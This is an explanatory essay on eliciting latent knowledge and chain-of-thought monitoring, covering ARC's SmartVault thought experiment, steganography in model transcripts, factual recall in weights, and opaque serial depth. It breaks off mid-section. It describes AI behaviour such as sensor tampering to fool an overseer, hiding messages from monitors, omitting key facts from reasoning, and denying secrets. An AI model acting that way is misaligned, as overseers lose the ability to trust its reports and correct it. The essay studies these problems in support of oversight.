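# Knowledge that never appears in an AI's reasoning transcript: facts in weights, computation in single forward passes, and omission

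## A predictor that must reason in English, and what its transcript leaves out

A reasoning transcript, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. Because it is in ordinary language and comes before the answer, people can read it and hope to find whatever led the model to that answer. Much AI safety work now depends on that hope. But a model can use a fact without writing it down, even when its transcript is clear and truthful.

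The worry that an AI may know things it does not report is older than today's transcripts. Its standard statement is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment. The problem is now known by the report's title or its initials, ELK.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues work through the problem using an invented building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them for her.

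Part of this AI is a predictor. It takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. People judge how good a sample of these forecasts look, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The rest of the AI searches through a great many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast this model rates highest. Most of these sequences are far too intricate for the owner to follow, but she only has to judge the picture at the end.

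The camera can show a diamond on its pedestal even when the pedestal is empty. Some plans let the thief leave a fake in the diamond's place, or put a screen in front of the lens that shows the room as it was. The forecast for such a plan looks as good as the forecast for a plan that works, and the search selects plans only by their forecasts. It may even favour tampering. ARC explained in the comments under its announcement of the report that corrupting the sensors stays about equally hard as the task gets more ambitious, whereas accomplishing the task gets harder.

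More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently sophisticated planner could get around them. They also don't want the owner to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from her own AI. They would rather find out from the predictor whether to trust the picture.

### What the predictor knows

The argument that the predictor contains information about the tampering rests on the accuracy of its forecasts. Under one plan, the thief puts up the screen and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips some hours later. A predictor whose internal calculation contained only a diamond sitting safely in a room would forecast the same picture all night and miss the rip. To forecast the rip, it has to keep track of the screen somehow. Even before the rip, the predictor must get from "the actuators move in this order" to "the camera shows a diamond",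 and in this case the actual chain of events connecting the two includes the tampering.

"Know" is a loaded word, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim to define it formally. They offer informal criteria for clear cases. The question must concern something concrete in the world, and the model must understand human language well enough to grasp what the questioner means. Some feature of the model's computation must vary reliably with the fact, and this correlation must be part of why the model succeeds at its task. The question of whether a diamond is missing easily meets these criteria. Latent knowledge is information of this sort that a model uses but does not state.

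One exchange in the announcement thread concerns perfect tampering, in which the camera gets its images from a box that simulates the room just as a human would expect it to be. A commenter argued that a predictor which treats this state exactly like a real, safe room is functionally the same as one that believes in the room, so it no longer has any latent knowledge of the difference. ARC answered that the model knows of the corruption in the sense that it brought the corruption about, and had to reason about the tampering to predict how the world would get into that state. This is a good answer, but it only places the knowledge at the point where the predictor works out the transition. It does not establish that the predictor still uses the fact afterwards, let alone that it would mention it.

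To extract the knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that learns to answer questions about what the predictor knows. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is happening, but it outputs answers in words instead of images. Training it requires questions with known answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. So a weak AI operates the vault for a while, and people can label what happened because any tampering it attempts is obvious.

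Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's representation of the world. If that representation is a list of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and converts their coordinates into an answer such as "inside the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the footage, the actions and the forecast to work out what a human would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers as long as the humans are right about everything. In the case of the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. If the people who label the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator will score better in training, because it reproduces the mistake.

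Most of the 2021 report describes attempts to make training produce the direct translator, each followed by a case where it fails. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A later reviewer in the announcement thread still called the problem open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under evaluators of graded strength, introduces the problem with the same pair of reporters.

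### Tokens, weights and forward passes

A language model is a predictor like the SmartVault's, but it predicts text instead of images, and how it produces that text affects what a transcript can contain.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. Large models have billions of weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from the output of the layer below. These temporary numbers are called activations, and they change with the input. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software uses these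 probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A transcript of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. Each pass performs a vast amount of arithmetic and outputs one token, usually a word or part of one. The rest of what it computes stays in the activations. Later passes can use some of it, because the model looks back at earlier positions in the text, but the reader sees only the tokens.

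A model's output also depends on what kind of text it infers it is continuing. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with an imagined conversation. Someone asks a language model what happens when you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked whether this is true, it answers that it is only a superstition. Neither answer is an error by the standard of the model's training, which taught it to produce likely continuations of text. The model had the correct fact throughout, but the first question did not elicit it.

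### Thinking out loud

Suppose the predictor in the SmartVault is a language model that must work out its forecasts in English before giving them. The owner could then read how it arrived at the picture it predicted. If a plan relied on a screen in front of the lens, she would expect the reasoning to mention the screen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) tried to start experiments of this kind at about the time of ARC's report. Its Visible Thoughts Project set out to test whether training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make the model easier to understand. The training data would be text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI asked writers for stories of about 1,000 steps, with about 250 words of the dungeon master's thoughts at each step. It offered $20,000 each for the first ten stories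 and another $1 million for a hundred more. A model about as capable as GPT-3 would then learn to write the next thought from the story so far, and to write the next piece of the story from the story so far and that thought.

In MIRI's sample story, a student at a magical academy hears a shout, and a friend remarks that it sounds like Morven, a first-year fire mage. The player learns only that, but the written thoughts add that Morven has run into a zombie and is about to attack it with fire, where neither student can see. The thoughts were meant to reveal this kind of off-screen fact, which is also what the SmartVault's owner wants to know. MIRI also wanted the thoughts to shape the story, rather than be explanations the model made up afterward, so that a person who disliked where the plot was going could change it by editing a thought.

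Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for plans that depend on AIs having thoughts humans can read, but still wanted the evidence. MIRI reported in May 2024 that it had shut the project down.

By then, prompting a model to work through a problem step by step had been found to raise its scores on reasoning tests, with no need for adventure stories. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed using such text for oversight. Her post, *Externalized reasoning oversight*, described two requirements. The first was a set of tests for whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, by which she meant whatever it takes to trust that objectionable reasoning could not go unnoticed. The second was models that pass those tests. Given both, automated tools could scan each transcript for signs of deception or attempts to gain power and stop the action before it happened, and developers could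 train the model to reason in ways they approve of. To build such models, Lanham suggested using fewer layers, so that a model can do less in a single pass and has to rely more on its text. She also suggested training an adversary to guess the final answer from the model's activations halfway through the transcript, and penalising the model whenever the adversary succeeds.

The case for this programme is strong. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, and the plans that people most want to catch are presumably long. Overseers can judge the reasoning as well as the result, and can do so before anything happens. English prose is also what these models are best at, as MIRI noted when it chose its task. The SmartVault would gain even more, because a predictor that did all its thinking in the owner's language would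 need no reporter to translate for it. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak says that ten years earlier, people expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, which would have left only their behaviour to go by. He considers it lucky that this didn't happen.

### The objection about cost

ARC's researchers knew of this approach and had a reply about its drawbacks. After publishing the report, ARC held a contest for solutions, and in the discussion a participant proposed rewarding the predictor during training for having concepts that people would recognise. A model would score higher if a researcher could easily find something in its internals that corresponded to diamonds, robbers and sensors.

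The researchers answered that the best concepts for forecasting may be ones that no human has, and that training will find them if it is free to use them. A predictor restricted to human concepts may forecast less well, and a competitor without the restriction would then have the better system. The researchers allowed that the idea might work in practice if the loss were modest and developers agreed among themselves to accept it, and they mentioned MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project as an attempt along those lines. But they said ARC was not looking for a solution of that form.

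The reason is that ARC required a solution to work however strange the predictor's internal workings were. The solution also had to be competitive, meaning that the honest system should take about as much computation to train and run as the ordinary one and do its original job about as well. Another participant asked whether this also ruled out reporters, since ARC was trying to steer them away from the way of answering that took the least computation. The reply was that if training the reporter takes roughly a tenth of the computation used to train the predictor, doubling it adds only another tenth, whereas interfering with how the predictor itself learns could hurt everything the system does.

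Developments since then have favoured written reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* recounts how models had been growing both more capable and more opaque, then began to improve by thinking for longer, which happened to produce readable text. The most capable models now all learn to work this way by default. Some commenters on Lanham's post had expected a "legibility penalty" because many decisions are easier to make than to justify, though they thought mathematics and programming might escape it. The penalty has not disappeared altogether. A later proposal, *architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning*, would let a model break off its internal computation early and continue in text. Because this can reduce accuracy, the proposal includes a setting that developers turn up where the stakes are high and down where accuracy on the task matters more.

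Still, developers avoided most of the loss in performance by asking for less than the participant in ARC's contest had. They have the model write in English but let it compute with whatever concepts it learns in training. MIRI said explicitly that its own project would do the same, requiring readable intermediate steps but leaving the internal computation to training. The success of models that reason in text is therefore a fair answer to the objection that reasoning in English hurts performance, but it doesn't answer the objection that the transcript can leave out what the model knows. A predictor could reason in English without forecasting any worse and never write that there is a screen in front of the camera, while another could write down everything it knows and forecast badly.

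### Hidden messages and missing knowledge

Even if a reader cannot find the sentence about the screen in the transcript, it may be hidden there. Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, for instance in the choice between two synonyms, so that another copy of the model can recover what a human reader cannot. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are beginning to show some ability to do this. It also explains that detection is difficult because the classical methods compare a suspect text with the known statistics of innocent text, which are not available for a model's reasoning. Lanham had already warned that training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable might encourage steganography.

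OpenAI measured how well models can control the form of their transcripts when instructed to, for example by leaving out the spaces between words. Their control got worse with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning (training by reward). For one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, the score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them improved their control only slightly. These results offer some reassurance, since a model that can't leave out spaces on request seems unlikely to be good at writing in code. However, a code that training had instilled gradually might not depend on following instructions.

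A transcript can also be in plain English, with no hidden message, and still leave out a fact. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The model may have the fact in its weights and use it without stating it, much as people use the grammar of their first language. A short inference may happen entirely within one forward pass. Or the model may write out the rest of its plan truthfully but omit the one step that matters to the owner. Even a perfect detector of hidden messages would not reveal the missing fact, and neither would clearer prose.

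A fact may be missing from a transcript because the AI left it out or because the AI never knew it. One commenter on Lanham's post imagined an AI that transforms the environment for some purpose of its own and kills people as a side effect, much as humans have wiped out many species without thinking about them. That AI's transcript would not mention the deaths because the AI never worked them out, so no method of reading the model could recover them. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, has to account for the screen to get its forecast right, so a transcript that omits the screen leaves out something the predictor knows.

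To confirm that a transcript is complete, the owner must already have some way of telling what reasoning went on inside the model. Lanham's first condition, the tests of authenticity, amounts to asking for such confirmation, and another commenter doubted that this was any easier than ELK. In the SmartVault, the owner would have to find the screen in the predictor's activations and then look for it in the text, but finding it in the activations is the job the reporter was supposed to do.

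## How facts are stored in weights and recalled without being written

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a language model continues with "Apple". The prompt doesn't contain this fact. The model recalls it from its weights in a single forward pass, without writing anything first. "Apple" appears in the text because it is the answer, but a fact that the model uses only as an intermediate step may not appear at all.

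### The recall of one fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how recall proceeds through the layers of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The study used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which that model completed correctly. Each sentence names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model supplies the attribute (Apple).

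Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that whatever the model has computed at "Music" can reach "by". The feed-forward sublayer, which many papers call the MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list of numbers at that position:

x(new) = x(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the contributions are added together, researchers can remove one and see what changes. Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in some experiments and set the output of chosen sublayers to zero in others.

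Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early feed-forward sublayers add many associations. To see them, the researchers converted the activations at that position into a ranking of words, using the same conversion the model applies after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-ranked words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early feed-forward sublayers cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

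Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model must predict the next word. Blocking that route lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. In somewhat later layers, attention extracts the required attribute from the subject's activations and brings it to the last position. Blocking attention to the subject at these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. At the subject's position, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among candidate words, but after attention extracted it, it ranked first in at least one layer for 68% of the sentences.

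These are small, old models, and the remaining 32% of sentences show that the account doesn't cover every case. Converting intermediate activations into words is also approximate, especially in the early layers. But the experiments show how much a model can compute about a subject to write one word. Most of what it retrieves about Iron Man is irrelevant to any particular sentence and stays in the activations.

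### Where the weights hold a fact

The idea that feed-forward layers supply the associations is older than these experiments. Mor Geva and others proposed it in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). A feed-forward sublayer multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, this amounts to a sum over many entries:

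output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each k is a key and each v is a value. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the sublayer adds to its output. Geva and her co-authors conjectured that a key responds to a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the words likely to follow. In the simplest version of this account, one key would respond to "Beats Music" and its value would make the model more likely to produce "Apple".

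In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores particular facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) explains their method, causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal, and the second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores the activations at one position and one layer to their values from the normal run. If this brings the right answer back, those activations carry something the answer depends on.

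Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing feed-forward weights directly. After a good edit, the model gives the new fact even when the prompt is reworded, and its answers about neighbouring subjects don't change. Ordinary further training of GPT-J inserted the new fact every time but made nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. The direct edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the decisive activations. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that these layers stored the facts. A later version of the method could edit up to 10,000 facts.

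That conclusion has not held up well. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), pointed out that a successful edit at some location doesn't show that the location was necessary, or even the best one to edit. They also changed facts by editing weights outside the locations that tracing had identified. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that the same editing methods work on some points of grammar, and called the account of facts in feed-forward weights "at best, an oversimplification". Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge Localization* (2024), argued that it was a mistake to assume that a fact sits in a few fixed neurons and to neglect attention. Geva and colleagues had already found that attention weights themselves linked the subject to its attribute in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2,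 and in 39% of such cases in GPT-J.

The key-value picture still describes the arithmetic, and researchers use it to interpret models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits activations into separately interpretable parts. But a fact seems to be spread across many layers, in both attention and feed-forward sublayers, so an overseer has no known place to look it up. For now, the practical way to find out whether a model has stored a fact is to run the model on an input that requires it.

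### How much fits in the weights, and how much in a transcript

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold by training models from scratch on nothing but biographies of imaginary people, as many as 20 million of them. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the researchers drew these details at random, they could calculate how many bits it takes to record them. For instance, they drew each birth date from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. From a trained model's accuracy, they could then calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

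The result was about 2 bits per parameter, over a wide range of model sizes and shapes. Models without any feed-forward layers stored nearly as much, which is further evidence that facts are not stored only in those layers. The figure measures facts a model can give in answer to a question, rather than sentences it can recite. It applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and fell to 1 bit with 100 appearances. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each lost nothing, but compressing them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. When junk text outnumbered useful text seven to one, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

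Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they were measuring something else. They trained models on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. A string that the model has memorised takes fewer bits to encode with the model's help than without it, and the saving is the amount memorised:

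bits memorised = bits to encode the string alone − bits to encode it given the model

They enlarged the set of strings until the total saving stopped growing. This maximum saving averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights. The largest model in their table of capacities has about 7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as an 8-billion-parameter model.

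*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the 2025 figure as a refinement of the earlier one and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. Treating the two figures as separate measurements is safer, because memorising a random string differs from being able to answer a question about a person. Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, and found a lower bound of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on one model. For facts, 2 bits remains the most relevant estimate, though a real model trained on messy text may well hold less.

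At 2 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold 16 billion bits. A 10,000-token transcript with a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 10,000 × log₂(128,000) bits, or about 170,000. English prose carries much less because many of its words are predictable. The weights therefore hold more than 90,000 times as much as the transcript could, so the transcript cannot list everything the model knows. If the capacity were only half a bit per parameter, the ratio would still be above 20,000.

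Any particular fact can still be written down. "There is a screen in front of the lens" takes nine words, and a 10,000-token transcript has room for it about a thousand times over. The SmartVault's owner wants only the one fact that bears on whether her diamond is safe, not an inventory of the predictor's knowledge. If the transcript omits that fact, lack of space isn't the reason, and a longer transcript wouldn't guarantee that the model included it.

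### Facts that no training document stated

A model can pick up facts that none of its training documents state, so knowing what was in the training data may not tell an overseer what is in the weights. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on distances between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example identified the place, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 km of it so that no nearby city would reveal its location.

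After training on about 5,000 examples for each place, the model was asked what City 50337 was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model wrote no reasoning before it answered. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use the fact to answer a question about local food, giving 57% probability to the correct food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. This required connecting the city to its country without writing the country down.

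Four other tasks had the same form. Models trained on individual inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions could often write out the functions' definitions. Models trained on single coin flips gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when the coin's true bias was 0.8 than when it was 0.7. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of examples would not have been enough. Models performed poorly, though better than chance, when the training data mixed two functions without naming either.

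GPT-3.5 more likely learned the identity of the city during fine-tuning, as thousands of small changes to its weights accumulated, than worked it out from recalled training examples when asked. To test theRecall explanation, the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt, again with no written reasoning allowed. The model essentially failed at the cities, the coins and a third task about hidden true-or-false values. There is no transcript of what happened during fine-tuning. If the model later reasons in writing about City 50337, it may state "this is Paris" as a premise or leave it out, but either way the reader won't find the distances that led to it.

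The model stated the fact when asked, so an overseer's difficulty is knowing that there is something to ask about. Treutlein and colleagues considered developers who delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints to it scattered elsewhere. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to piece such facts together in settings that matter for safety, because the results were unreliable even on purpose-built data. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now several generations old, so that judgement is a weak guide to current systems. Models can also learn facts about themselves in a similar way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to always pick the risky option could afterwards, in some circumstances, report "I am risky".

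### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

Other facts stay hidden even when someone asks the right question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another model marked them right or wrong. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

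The result depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of the answer, or of "True" when someone asks the model whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe, trained on separate questions, ranked answers better than any external score for every model and question type. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

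One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never came up in 1,000 attempts, although "Volvo" did. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

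This is strong evidence that the model holds something it doesn't express, but in these extreme cases the researchers had to supply the right answer themselves. The probe shows that the activations distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" once both have been proposed as answers, but not that "Volvo Buses" was present in the activations while the model was writing "BMW".

Several papers from 2026 suggest that much of this knowledge is difficult for models to recall but not inaccessible. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in two phrasings and in both directions, for example where Oasis played their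 first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63% of those it had encoded.

On this view, a model may recall a seemingly inaccessible fact when the prompt resembles the text it learned the fact from. Sometimes the first token of the answer is enough. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Some of the gain could be guessing, since the first token gives away part of the answer. But random or wrong first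 tokens reduced accuracy, and the models could also answer most of the questions that the hint helped them answer by reasoning in writing without it.

Written reasoning helps models recall facts such as where a band first played, which is surprising because there are no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in *Thinking to Recall*. The first is that models write down related facts, which make the right one easier to retrieve. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a short list of such facts, with any statement of the answer removed, it recovered most of the benefit with its reasoning switched off. A person reading this kind of transcript would at least see the related facts the model brought up before answering.

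The other reason is that the model apparently uses the extra forward passes that come with longer output to continue its search, which the transcript doesn't show. The researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length accounted for some of the gain. However, filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and very long filler reduced accuracy. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't search their own memory as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

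### What it takes to know a fact

Whether a model "knew" the maker of the Volvo B58 depends on the definition of knowledge. Under a common definition, which *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) adopts, a model knows a fact if it answers the corresponding question correctly. Fierro and colleagues challenge this definition in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), noting that a model may complete a sentence correctly but fail on a paraphrase. They also ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. When they surveyed philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.

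When reading transcripts, it helps to separate three meanings of "knowledge". A fact is decodable if an outside tool can recover it from the model's activations, as the probe in *Inside-Out* did. It is in use if it affects what the model does, which researchers test by interfering with it. For example, when Geva and colleagues cut the route from "Beats Music" to the end of the sentence, "Apple" became less likely. A fact is statable if the model gives it when asked directly, as GPT-3.5 often did with City 50337.

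A fact can have any of these properties without the others. "Ultron" is decodable from GPT-2's activations at "Iron Man" whether or not it is relevant to the sentence. A model that can state that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck may still not use that fact, and continue a story as if they did. Conversely, models trained to keep a secret act on a fact but deny it when asked. Whether a model can state a fact also depends on the question, as with the facts that models could supply in one direction but not the other.

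Christiano and colleagues' criteria for latent knowledge come closest to requiring that the model use a fact, since the knowledge has to be part of why the model succeeds. A transcript can't show whether a fact meets that standard. Writing "there is a screen in front of the lens" shows that the predictor can state the fact, but its forecast may not depend on it. The predictor may also use the fact without writing it. Finding the fact in the activations would show only that it can be decoded. Showing that the predictor uses it would require altering the part of the activations that represents the screen and checking whether the forecast still includes the screen ripping.

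## How many steps fit in one forward pass

The SmartVault's predictor might have to work out several things to forecast that the screen will rip. It might need to infer that an actuator lowers a panel, that the panel hangs in front of the lens, that it has caught on a bracket, and that its weight will tear it within hours. Each step depends on the one before. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence in one forward pass. This limit is the best reason to expect long chains of reasoning to appear in a transcript, but it is a much weaker reason to expect any particular fact to appear there.

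### Up, across, and back through the text

In a forward pass, information moves up through the layers at every position in the text at once, and attention carries it to later positions. It can't move back down, so an early layer can use what a late layer has computed only if the model writes a token, which the next pass takes in at the first layer.

A cache links the passes, as the text does. The software stores activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and attention in later passes reads them directly. A model can therefore work something out at one word and use it fifty words later without having written it. But the cache doesn't carry results back to lower layers. Suppose layer 20 of a 26-layer model works out that the panel will cover the lens. Layer 21 can read this result at the same position and at every later one, and layer 22 can build on layer 21's output. The chain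 ends at layer 26, so the model has only six layers in which to build on the result, however many more tokens it processes.

Writing a token lets the model feed a result back into its first layer, though a token carries very little information. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token holds at most 18 bits. By comparison, each layer of the one-billion-parameter version outputs 1,152 numbers at every position.

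Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for monitoring transcripts on this bottleneck. They argue that if a task needs enough dependent steps, a transformer has to use its transcript as working memory, so some of what it relies on must appear there. They add that people can by default understand this text, because models learn from human text to use words much as humans do. Readability, unlike the need to write, doesn't follow from the architecture. It is an observation about current models, and heavier reinforcement learning might change it. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done silently, which helps monitors, but Korbak and colleagues don't consider this tendency robust.

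### What complexity theory adds

Theorists have proved versions of this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. London and Kanade review these results and add their own in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). Without written reasoning, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what can be computed by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. If the transformer's arithmetic has fixed precision, circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce it, which puts it in the class AC0. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the circuits also need gates that test whether at least a set number of their inputs are on, and the class is TC0.

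With written intermediate steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some of these problems, such as planning a course of action when each action has uncertain results.

London and Kanade's own theorems are about filler, such as a row of dots added to the input. With enough filler, fixed-precision transformers can compute everything in AC0, which they can't do without it. In an experiment, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but apparently only with filler. Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel but adds no sequential steps. On this account, when Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts after "Let me think." was repeated many times, the repetition would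 have let it search more widely but not carry out a longer chain of inferences.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the number of steps a particular 62-layer model can take on a particular page of text.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit for real models. They count elementary operations rather than layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer and because an attention layer does more in sequence than a simple multiplication by weights.

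Their circuits carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs' sums in pairs, and so on. The depth of a function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (length of the longest path in C)

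The size of C may grow only as a power of the number of weights. Without this restriction, a circuit could be a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input, and any computation would look shallow.

To apply this to a model that writes a transcript, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all its forward passes into one large circuit, with the output of each pass feeding into the next. They then mark some points in the circuit, called nodes, as interpretable, meaning that a person can understand the information there. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens of the prompt, the transcript and the answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation that runs from marked nodes to a marked node without passing through another:

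opaque serial depth = max over interpretable nodes u of depth(f_u)

Here f_u is the function that computes u from the nearest interpretable nodes before it.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That is 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
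- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 24 multiplications in all, but any one path includes only three.

The same counting gives a general bound for a transformer. Let L be the number of layers, D the length of the list of activations at each position, and T the number of tokens. The longest operations in a feed-forward layer are sums over lists of about D numbers, which take on the order of log D steps. Attention does sums of this kind too, and also sums over all the tokens it looks back at, which take log T. Each layer therefore needs on the order of log T + log D steps. The layers run one after another,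 so the whole pass needs

O(L(log T + log D))

where O means "at most this, up to a constant factor". Because every token is an interpretable node, no opaque path is longer than a single pass. The last token sets the bound, since it has the most text to look back over.

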